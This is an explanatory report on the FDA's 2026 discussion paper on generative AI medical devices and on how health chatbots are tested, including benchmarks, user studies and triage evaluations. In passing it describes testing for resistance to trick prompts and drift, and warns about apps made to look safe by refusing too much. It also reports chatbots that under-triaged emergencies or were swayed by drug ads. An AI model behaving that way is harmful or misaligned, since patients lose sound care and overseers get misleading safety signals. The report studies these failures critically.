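On 18 August 2026 the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence published the discussion paper on generative AI devices, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a proposed rule, and the FDA states that it does not propose policy changes or set out what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. A company that applies now faces the same three routes as before. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before release fit within existing processes, while those about monitoring afterwards may need new authority.

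Firmer policy may take a while. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). However, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

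The paper contains two main ideas for testing: a grid for rating risk, and an assessment of competence modelled on the way doctors qualify.

### Rating the risk

One axis of the grid is activity, meaning how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four levels with the FDA's examples. The least independent software gives non-directive information, such as a score for someone's risk of a future heart problem. The next level is action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The other two levels cover software that acts by itself, for instance by assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug, either under a health professional's supervision or fully autonomously.

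The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs a hospital visit or how to adjust a daily insulin dose ranks high, even though the software only informs the user. Lenz compares the grid with the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. When software acts more independently, fewer people can catch its mistakes, so the probability of harm rises.

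The FDA would classify a function by its substance rather than its label. An answer can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A chat can also begin with general facts about headaches and end with an instruction to double a dose, so the agency is considering rating an app on the course that conversations realistically take.

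It is also considering a higher rating for apps used by patients, who are less able to judge an answer, and for functions that measure something, since users usually cannot check a measurement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, objects to treating an app as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change to a medicine. That distinction is fair, but the activity axis already captures it. The Chamber's argument also depends on a professional seeing the output before the patient acts, but 42% of the people in KFF's poll who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a professional.

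The FDA has not placed the five kinds of app described earlier on its grid. Its descriptions suggest roughly the following.

| App | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep and fitness coach | Non-directive information, or mild direction | Limited |
| Symptom checker | Directs action once it tells the user to seek care or stay at home | Limited for a mild rash, severe for chest pain |
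| Therapy chatbot | Directs action when it sets exercises or advises on a crisis | Severe if it mishandles a suicidal user |
| General chatbot with a health feature | Ranges from non-directive to action-directing, often within one conversation | Limited to severe, depending on the question |
| AI that issues prescriptions | Takes action, with or without supervision | Moderate for a strep antibiotic, severe for a drug with a narrow safe dose |

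The grid covers only functions that are legally devices, so it would exclude a sleep coach sold as a general wellness product and might exclude a general chatbot. The activity axis fits therapy least well because it is designed for software that gives information for someone to act on, whereas in therapy the conversation is itself the treatment.

### Benchmarking

Under the FDA's proposal, a company would first benchmark its device by testing it without patients on a fixed, reusable set of tasks. The company would test the finished product that users will get, including its instructions, search tools and safety filters. Testing the foundation model alone would not count, because an app can perform worse than its model, for example if the company has set it to keep every answer short.

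Innolitics lists ten elements from which a manufacturer would choose according to the product's purpose and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | How soon the app escalates as a case worsens, and whether it reassures too much or sends too many people to hospital |
| Staying within its scope | Resistance to trick prompts, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing legitimate questions |
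| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence where evidence is disputed or outdated |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Sensible follow-up questions, and no settling on one diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Language the user understands, empathy, no coercion, no encouragement to trust the app blindly |
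| Reliability | Similar answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question, or prolong the chat |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and reading level |
| Taking actions | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, and asking a human before an irreversible step |

A tester might play a user who first mentions heartburn and only in the fifth message adds that the pain has spread to the left arm. The app passes if it then immediately urges emergency care. An app that sends every user with heartburn to hospital fails, because the FDA counts unnecessary care, anxiety and the eventual loss of trust as harms. An app also fails if it refuses too often, so a developer cannot make it look safe just by having it refuse.

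The manufacturer would fix the scope, the scoring rules and the pass mark before testing, so that it could not lower the mark after seeing the results. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. A panel whose members discuss each case is a stricter standard, because it will catch mistakes that an ordinary busy doctor makes. If testers look only at averages, a comparison with the median doctor can also hide unusual errors. An app could match that doctor on 99 cases and then make an error in the hundredth that hardly any doctor would make.

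The FDA names three problems with public test sets. A foundation model may have been trained on the questions and answers (contamination), in which case a high score partly measures memory. Most products may score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them (saturation). Test cases may also be unrepresentative of the people who will use the product. Doctors tend to write cases in complete sentences and include the relevant facts, while frightened patients often write in fragments and leave relevant facts out.

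### Clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not show how a device performs in real use, so it would pair benchmarking with clinical confirmation, which means checking the device on real patient data, in a clinical workflow or with people. The FDA describes five approaches, which Innolitics orders by rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device.

Retrospective evaluation is the cheapest form of testing. The manufacturer runs the app on past inputs from real patients, such as stored messages to a clinic, and compares its answers with what the patients turned out to have. Synthetic cases may fill gaps in the data. This approach works well for scans but less well for conversations, because a symptom checker may ask questions that the stored messages don't answer, such as whether the pain gets worse on exertion.

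In a shadow deployment, the app works on live cases while staff record its answers and keep them from influencing care. For example, a symptom checker could run on calls to a nurse's advice line. The company would learn how well the app handles real callers, accents and background noise, but not how callers would have responded to its advice.

Medical schools have long trained actors to play patients in exams, and a company can use them to test its app. They can answer the app's questions and react to its tone, but they work from a coherent script and are not ill or worried.

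The manufacturer can also ask clinicians to judge how the app handles real cases. Where practical, it is better not to tell them which answers came from the software, because they may mark an answer more harshly or more leniently if they know a machine wrote it.

In a prospective study, researchers recruit people to use the app and track what happens to them. The most rigorous version is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to the app and others to usual care or a search engine. It is the only one of the five that directly measures whether people using the app seek the right care sooner or recover better than they would have without it. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. But it is hard to see how anything less could show that a therapy chatbot helps its users, because many people with depression get better over a few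 months without treatment.

Lenz finds all five approaches reasonable and notes that there are precedents in other types of device. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be essentially verification and validation, which every device maker already performs. She thinks the new names may confuse as much as they clarify. Covington likewise sees no separate standard of evidence for generative AI. If the FDA adopted the proposal, a competency assessment would most likely become part of the evidence in a 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval submission.

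### Who runs the tests

A manufacturer that designs, takes and scores its own test has an interest in the result. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could maintain test data, carry out parts of the assessment or provide the clinicians who judge difficult answers. The FDA would expect those clinicians to be independent of both the manufacturer and the company that built the foundation model.

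An outside organisation could also keep a bank of unpublished questions and give the same exam to every symptom checker, which even an honest manufacturer could not do alone. Developers could not train on the answers, and reviewers could compare scores across products. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as open to such a common exam. Someone would have to fund the testers, however, and manufacturers who could choose and pay their own testers might favour the most lenient.

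A large language model (LLM) can also serve as the judge. The FDA writes that its expectations of independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Interest in this approach comes from the time human grading takes. If a doctor takes ten minutes to grade a conversation, 3,000 conversations take 500 hours, and a second opinion on each doubles that. Innolitics suggests having people grade perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 reports and using those grades to train a model to mark the rest, with human audits. The firm builds such systems for clients, so it would gain from their acceptance. The greater worry is that the judge and the model it grades may be wrong in the same way, in which case the judge will pass the errors that matter most. A sample marked by people can reveal this only if it includes enough serious errors.

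### How far the comparison with doctors goes

The idea of examining software like a trainee doctor came from outside the FDA. In 2024 David Blumenthal, a physician who once coordinated US policy on health information technology, and Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA, argued that regulators should treat clinical generative AI more like a clinician than a device. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues later proposed licensing it, with rigorous preparation before release and supervision once it is in use. Bressman presents this as an alternative to the FDA's current pathways, not as a finished plan.

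According to Innolitics, the FDA cites a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. In the agency's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two such studies found generative AI too broad, changeable and opaque for current device rules, and recommended exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. The FDA has borrowed the exam and supervised practice, but not the kind of licence that American states grant people to practise medicine. It would still authorise a product for a stated use.

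The comparison with medical students is strongest on the problem that made the FDA look for a new method, which is that a regulator cannot test a chatbot on every question it might receive. Nobody tests a medical student on every patient they might meet either. Examiners sample their knowledge and judgement, supervisors watch them with real patients, and society accepts the remaining uncertainty. Software is easier to examine in one respect, because it can be run through the same exam thousands of times overnight.

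A medical exam can be short because graduates have had years of training and people's abilities tend to go together. A graduate who calculates a child's dose correctly can almost certainly also read a thermometer. A language model may answer a hard question and then fail when someone rewords it, so its score is weaker evidence than a doctor's of how it will handle questions that weren't on the test. This is a reason to test software on many more cases than a doctor's exam covers, and to include easy ones.

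Doctors also differ from one another, so one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a flaw in a popular app reaches all its users at once. An app with an error rate that the profession tolerates in individual doctors may therefore injure thousands of people in similar ways before anyone notices the pattern. The supplier may also replace the model soon after it passes a test, whereas a newly qualified doctor remains the same person.

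Digital Health Insights raises the question of how much leeway an app should get for mistakes. Doctors make mistakes, and no rule takes away their licence after a fixed number. Whether an app should get the same tolerance depends partly on who can be held to account, since a doctor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit and software cannot. It also depends on what the patient would do without the app. A parent awake at 2 a.m. with a feverish child may be choosing between the app and a search engine, so an app somewhat worse than a median doctor could still be an improvement. The same app would do harm if the parent used it instead of taking the child to a doctor.

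### How many cases are enough

The FDA concedes that some of its confirmation studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", and it asks how large they should be. For rare, dangerous errors, the minimum number of different cases can be calculated in the same way as the figure of about 300 repeats of a single question.

Let p be the rate at which an app makes a dangerous error. The chance that one case passes without an error is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all do so is (1 − p)^n. The chance that testing reveals at least one error is therefore

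1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault occurs at rate p, a tester who wants a 95% chance of catching it needs n test cases, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, n is about 3/p.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Independent cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If an app makes no errors in about 300 test cases, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. The 95% means that an app with a true error rate of 1% or higher would get through 300 cases without an error less than 5% of the time. A company that finds one dangerous answer needs 473 cases in all, instead of 299, to support the same 1% claim.

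Even a 0.1% rate of dangerous answers may be too high. At that rate, an app that handles a million conversations a month would give 1,000 dangerous answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the answers are and what users would have done without the app, and no formula can determine it.

The mix of test cases matters as much as the total number. Suppose one conversation in 100 concerns an emergency. A random sample of 3,000 conversations then contains about 30 emergencies, and if the app handles all of them correctly, the company can rule out only miss rates above roughly 10%. To rule out miss rates above 1%, the app must handle about 300 emergencies without a miss, and finding that many would take about 30,000 random conversations. Benchmarking has an advantage over observing ordinary use here, because testers can write the 300 emergencies themselves. The company also needs 300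 emergencies from each group of users about which it wants to make a separate claim, such as children or people who write in Spanish.

These figures assume independent cases, but replies in the same conversation are rarely independent because each builds on the ones before. If an app misreads "I can't keep anything down", its later advice will probably be poor too, and a tester may count several errors that come from one mistake. Error-free replies in the same conversation also provide overlapping evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of replies in each conversation and r measures how strongly their errors are correlated. If r is 0.5, 300 replies from 30 conversations of ten replies each carry about as much information as 55 independent cases, so finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 5%.

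Counting each conversation as one case is safer, but even whole conversations may overlap. If 100 patient stories are each worded three ways, the test still covers only 100 patients. If one doctor wrote all the stories, they share that doctor's idea of how illness looks. A fixed script also soon stops making sense, because the app's second question depends on the user's answer to its first. Testers therefore need an actor or a simulated patient who can respond.

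If graders miss one dangerous answer in five, a test that finds none needs 373 cases instead of 299 to rule out the same 1% rate of dangerous answers.

### What the public comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, including some from patients, health care providers and device companies. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the commenters' advice varied widely.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, supports combining benchmarks with clinical confirmation but dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of defined tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognising when to escalate, with a clear account of where a system fails. Most of the FDA's ten elements already resemble such tasks, so the disagreement is mainly about what a company may claim after passing. Under the Chamber's more cautious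 wording, a good score on history-taking would not count as proof that a system practises medicine well.

The Chamber also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same spot on the grid. It fears that if a small change in a product's description brings a much heavier burden, companies will design around the boundary between categories. That fear is reasonable, because companies already word their claims to stay on the wellness side of the law. The Chamber wants the FDA to write the tests with industry and standards bodies. Companies know their products best, but they would be helping to write the tests for their own products.

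Provider groups told the FDA that the makers of generative tools are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). A small practice cannot run 3,000 test conversations before it recommends an app, but leaving evaluation to developers makes independent checking more important.

AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, argued that the FDA's existing powers over devices were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*).

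Some patient advocates are more concerned about which products have to be tested at all. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health. The FDA's proposal would not provide this because it covers only devices. In an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in practice, patients asked above all for stronger reporting after release.

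The FDA says that the amount of evidence could rise with a product's risk. Lawyers at Covington point out that it does not set a level of evidence for any part of the grid or explain how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device, which help decide whether a product needs a 510(k), De Novo review or premarket approval. This gap affects every manufacturer. The maker of a symptom checker, for example, can work out that its advice on chest pain belongs near the severe end, but cannot tell from the paper whether that means 300 test cases or 3,000, or whether stored records would be enough to avoid a trial with patients.

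## What studies of health chatbots show about testing

Researchers have already tried most of the FDA's proposed methods on health chatbots. The results differ so much between methods that the same product could pass or fail depending on which test the company chose. Scores on written questions have been a particularly poor guide to what happens when members of the public use a chatbot.

### Grading written answers

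HealthBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the reply. Physicians set criteria for each conversation in advance, and a second language model marks the reply against them. The reply gains points for each desirable criterion it meets and loses points for each undesirable one. Its score is its points divided by the most it could have earned.

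Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. The physicians might award 8 points for warning that a very young baby with a fever needs urgent care, award 5 for asking the baby's age, and deduct 7 for giving a medicine dose that ignores the baby's weight. A reply that includes the warning and such a dose, but doesn't ask the baby's age, would score 1 point out of a possible 13.

The scores below, out of 100, come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). "Hard" is a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, "Consensus" keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and "Professional" tests how well a model helps clinicians.

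| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On the main test it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 1,760 characters, so its raw score of 56.9 became 58.3.

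A reply loses points for leaving out a helpful detail as well as for giving bad advice, and the average score doesn't separate the two. A score of 58 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of the replies were dangerous. The average also doesn't show how bad a model's worst answers are. In 2025, scores fell by about a third when testers measured worst-case performance.

The Consensus scores have barely moved, a sign of the saturation that the FDA warns about. OpenAI thinks the main HealthBench is also nearing the point where differences in scores are mostly noise, and it recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress. But HealthBench Professional tests models on clinicians' work, so it provides little evidence of how well a model serves patients.

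OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compared the company's models with physicians, who replied to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel reviewed 3,500 replies, rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the result suggests that current models can write a good answer to a clear question. The panel did not see how patients would act on the answers.

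Benchmarks can also miss how models behave in the products the public uses. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares models' responses to identical prompts sent through a programming interface (API) and through their public chatbots, and reports that the results can differ. A benchmark that leaves out advertising would also miss its effect on the advice. In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians, in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of replies that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

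### What happens when people ask the questions

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested people and chatbots together in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The study had 1,298 UK participants, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Some used one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and a model from the company Cohere, all from 2024. A control group could use any other method, such as an internet search.

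When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. But people using the same models identified relevant conditions in only about a third of cases and chose the right action in about 44% at best, which was no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) identifies three places where the conversation failed:

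- Users often did not know which facts the chatbot needed, so they left some out.
- Small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers.
- Replies mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart.

*AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that some users also misunderstood or ignored the advice. Doctors ask questions to get details that patients leave out, and a chatbot could do the same. Testers can check whether the wording of a question changes the answer by rewording each question several times, without recruiting anyone. Replies that mix good and bad suggestions are a harder problem to detect in a benchmark, because a physician or language model marking the reply can recognise the good suggestion, while the user may pick the bad one.

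The models scored five points short of perfect on naming conditions when they worked alone. The score was 60 points lower when people took part, and a better result on the models-only test would have given a regulator almost no information about that gap. The gap was smaller for choosing an action, at about 12 points, partly because the models were not very good at that on their own.

The study is a limited guide to current apps. Its participants acted out a written scenario, and someone who is really ill may notice more, or may panic. Ten scenarios cover little of medicine. Developers have since replaced all three models several times, so the percentages are out of date. The design is still useful because anyone can repeat it with a new model.

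A cheaper option is to have a second AI model play the patient. Bean's team tried this too, but the simulated patients did not predict the failures the team saw with real people. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, simulates online consultations. Its developers checked that the simulated patients stick to the facts of a case and raise the concerns in their instructions, but do not claim that real patients would behave the same way.

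In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but it saw no increase in undesirable replies in an online trial with real users. OpenAI built the simulations to be difficult, so they may have revealed a weakness that rarely shows in ordinary use. Or the online trial may have been too small or too poorly monitored to detect an increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

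### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

ChatGPT Health opened to the public in January 2026, and a team at Mount Sinai in New York soon published an independent test of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues' *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 60 cases written by clinicians. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, producing 960 replies. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, whether anyone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three physicians had independently set the right level of urgency for each case, on a four-step scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

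In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but sometimes missed diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and the early stages of respiratory failure. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health explained the danger of a patient's breathing symptoms and then advised waiting.

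The abstract also gives figures of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents them as error rates, but ChatGPT Health got 52% of emergencies wrong, which leaves 48% correct, so both figures are probably shares of correct answers. If so, ChatGPT Health over-triaged about 65% of the non-urgent cases, sending people to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

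Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that the 52% depends heavily on how the researchers asked. The original instructions required the product to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The figure also comes from only four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each case appeared in 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 replies rated the urgency too low. Of those 33, 28 were about asthma. Because the 64 replies came from only four cases, they provide much less evidence than 64 independent cases would.

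The team then ran the same four cases, without the 16 variations, on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| How the models received the case and answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one letter | 17% |
| Patient's own words, one letter | 21% |
| Patient's own words, free reply | 50% |

The free-text replies scored worst, but the scoring had no category for conditional advice. Every reply counted as a miss was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, though many told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or symptoms returned. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, having to answer with a letter caused the misses. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in 4 of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely.

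The reply weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in public use. Fraile Navarro's team could not get access to ChatGPT Health and tested other models instead, so the reply does not show that the product is safe. In the Mount Sinai study, the advice also shifted strongly towards less urgent care (an odds ratio of 11.7) when someone in the story played down the symptoms. The question format alone cannot explain this shift, because the format was the same with and without that remark.

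Fraile Navarro and colleagues want testers to answer a chatbot's questions from a script before scoring its advice. In their test, 37% of the free-form replies asked the patient something, but the test ended before anyone could respond.

### Therabot, a therapy app tested on patients first

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot for mental health treatment, and ran a randomised trial before offering it to the public (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

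Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list in all three groups. News reports focused on a 51% fall in depression symptoms, which compares users with their own condition at the start. The comparison with the waiting list is more informative. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, so more than two fifths of the improvement would probably have happened without the app. The remaining 3.5 points are a substantial benefit, but in a study without a comparison group, all 6.1 would have appeared to be Therabot's effect.

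The Therabot trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, so it could not separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of regular attention and expecting to get better. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when needed, so the trial tested a supervised product. It was also too small and short to find rare harms. Even so, it measured whether patients got better, which no benchmark can do. The result applies to the version tested, not to other companies' therapy chatbots, and that version ran on fine-tuned open models that are now far out of date.

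### Has the gap narrowed?

Test scores have clearly improved since Bean's study, and newer models ask users for missing details more often. Results from late-2026 studies of actual use are less consistent. None of the studies below repeats Bean's comparison, so they cannot show directly how much of the gap remains.

The largest randomised study of health chatbots comes from Google. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) recruited US adults who were preparing for a doctor's appointment between November 2025 and May 2026. Some got a chatbot given minimal instructions. The rest got one that, in a set order, asked about their situation, explained what to expect, and built a list of questions for the doctor. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

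| Measure | Basic chatbot | Structured chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians rated it well matched to the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Users felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Users felt confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |

Both products use Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a benchmark of the model would have given them the same score. The improvement came entirely from the instructions around the model, which supports the FDA's idea of testing the finished product. It also suggests that developers can fix some of the failures Bean found, since the structured chatbot asks for facts users might leave out.

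The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the users'. Clinicians can judge whether advice is safe, but this result suggests they are poor at predicting whether a patient will find it useful, so a panel of doctors cannot replace users in testing.

The study was less demanding than Bean's because nobody had to decide whether they were having an emergency. The researchers excluded people with known mental health disorders and pregnant women. Of 5,960 people who agreed to take part, only 802 (13%) had a conversation that counted, and those 802 may have been unusually keen. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so it doesn't show that either is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

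Google has also tested a chatbot on patients in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added information in as many as six chats. By the calculation used earlier for tests with no failures, having no stops in 98 chats rules out only a rate above about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

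Results from real conversations with ordinary ChatGPT are less favourable. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026 and used another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate the safety of the replies. It rated 21% to 26% of the conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. For questions about symptoms or existing conditions, the share was 33% to 48%.

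The researchers then gave the rating model what each user had revealed in earlier chats, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice about fasting may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Fitness conversations went from among the safest to among the riskiest once the ratings took users' conditions into account. American law mostly leaves fitness coaches unreviewed because their advice seems low-risk, but this result suggests that it isn't for some users.

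The share of high-risk conversations rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of the four countries. This is weak evidence that the models became less safe. People may trust newer models with harder questions and hold longer conversations with them. The researchers scored each conversation by its riskiest reply, so longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. No clinician checked the ratings, and the volunteers do not represent their countries. The results stop at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. Still, they are a reason to doubt that performance in real use has improved as much as benchmark scores.

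The gap has probably narrowed for apps that question users carefully, but nobody knows by how much. To find out, researchers would have to give current chatbots to members of the public and compare the results with those of a control group that had no chatbot.

### What each test can establish before release

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of written questions | The app knows the medicine and avoids the mistakes its testers listed | Whether users will supply the facts or follow the advice |
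| Written cases with one detail changed | That detail does not distort the advice | How often the app fails in public |
| Simulated patients | The app asks questions and stays safe over a long chat | Whether real people would behave like the simulation |
| Stored conversations from an earlier product | The app copes with the way real people write | What users would have said and done next |
| Supervised use by patients | The app works in practice, without frequent serious faults | Rare dangers, and any benefit if there is no comparison group |
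| Randomised study with users | People do better with the app than with the stated alternative | Rare harms, long-term effects and later versions |

A regulator can use inexpensive tests with clearly written cases to reject an app, because an app that misses emergencies in those cases is unlikely to do better with vague ones. These tests are not enough to approve an app that tells people whether to seek care, since the models in Bean's study passed the equivalent test on diagnosis but their users still failed.

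Bean's method is much quicker than a clinical trial, which companies will say takes too long. Google's visit-preparation study ran for six months and appeared in October 2026, well after newer models had replaced the one it tested. In Bean's method, the volunteers are healthy and work from scenarios, so a wrong answer harms nobody, and a company can recruit them online and repeat the study when it changes the model. Of the FDA's ideas for clinical confirmation, using trained actors comes closest to this, but actors know their part too well to make the mistakes the test needs to capture. Untrained volunteers leave things out and misread replies. Such a study would be a reasonable minimum before a symptom checker is released. A therapy app needs to be tested with patients, because volunteers cannot act out recovery from depression.

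### Compared with no care

Defenders of health chatbots argue that these tests use the wrong standard, because many users, such as a parent awake at 2 a.m., have no doctor to ask. This is a fair objection to the ChatGPT Health study and to the ratings of real conversations, because neither measured what people would have done without the product.

Whether an app improves on what people would do without it depends on who uses it. Suppose an app correctly sends 80 of every 100 people with an emergency to hospital, and all 100 follow its advice. If only 50 would have gone anyway, the app gets care to 30 more people. If 90 would have gone anyway, 10 fewer get care. The app would help the first group and harm the second, with the same test score. A company that sells to people with good access to doctors therefore can't defend its product by citing its benefits for people with no access.

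Researchers can also test this objection. Bean's control group used what people already have, including search engines, and participants using 2024 chatbots did no better. Therabot did beat a waiting list. The Brighter Side of News' *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care* reports that nearly 75% of its users were receiving no other mental health treatment, so a waiting list was a realistic comparison for them. The trial would have needed a group receiving ordinary therapy to provide a realistic comparison for the rest, and for anyone who might give up a therapist to use an app.

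## Releasing an app in stages under supervision

Few app companies can recruit the roughly 3,000 people a trial would need to rule out dangerous errors above a rate of 0.1%. Users of a popular app may have that many conversations with it in a day. Some regulators therefore want to allow the early release of promising products to a small group of patients, supervised by professionals, and to widen the release as evidence builds up.

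### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about generative devices before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). The agency raised the idea in its August discussion paper and took comments until 19 October.

The best argument for the trade is that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce how AI devices perform in real use, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* concludes. Regulators may also be giving up less than it seems. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) describes a study that found only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices had evidence on patients' outcomes. But most of those devices mark images for a specialist who can overrule them, so having so little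 evidence is more dangerous for an app that talks to patients directly.

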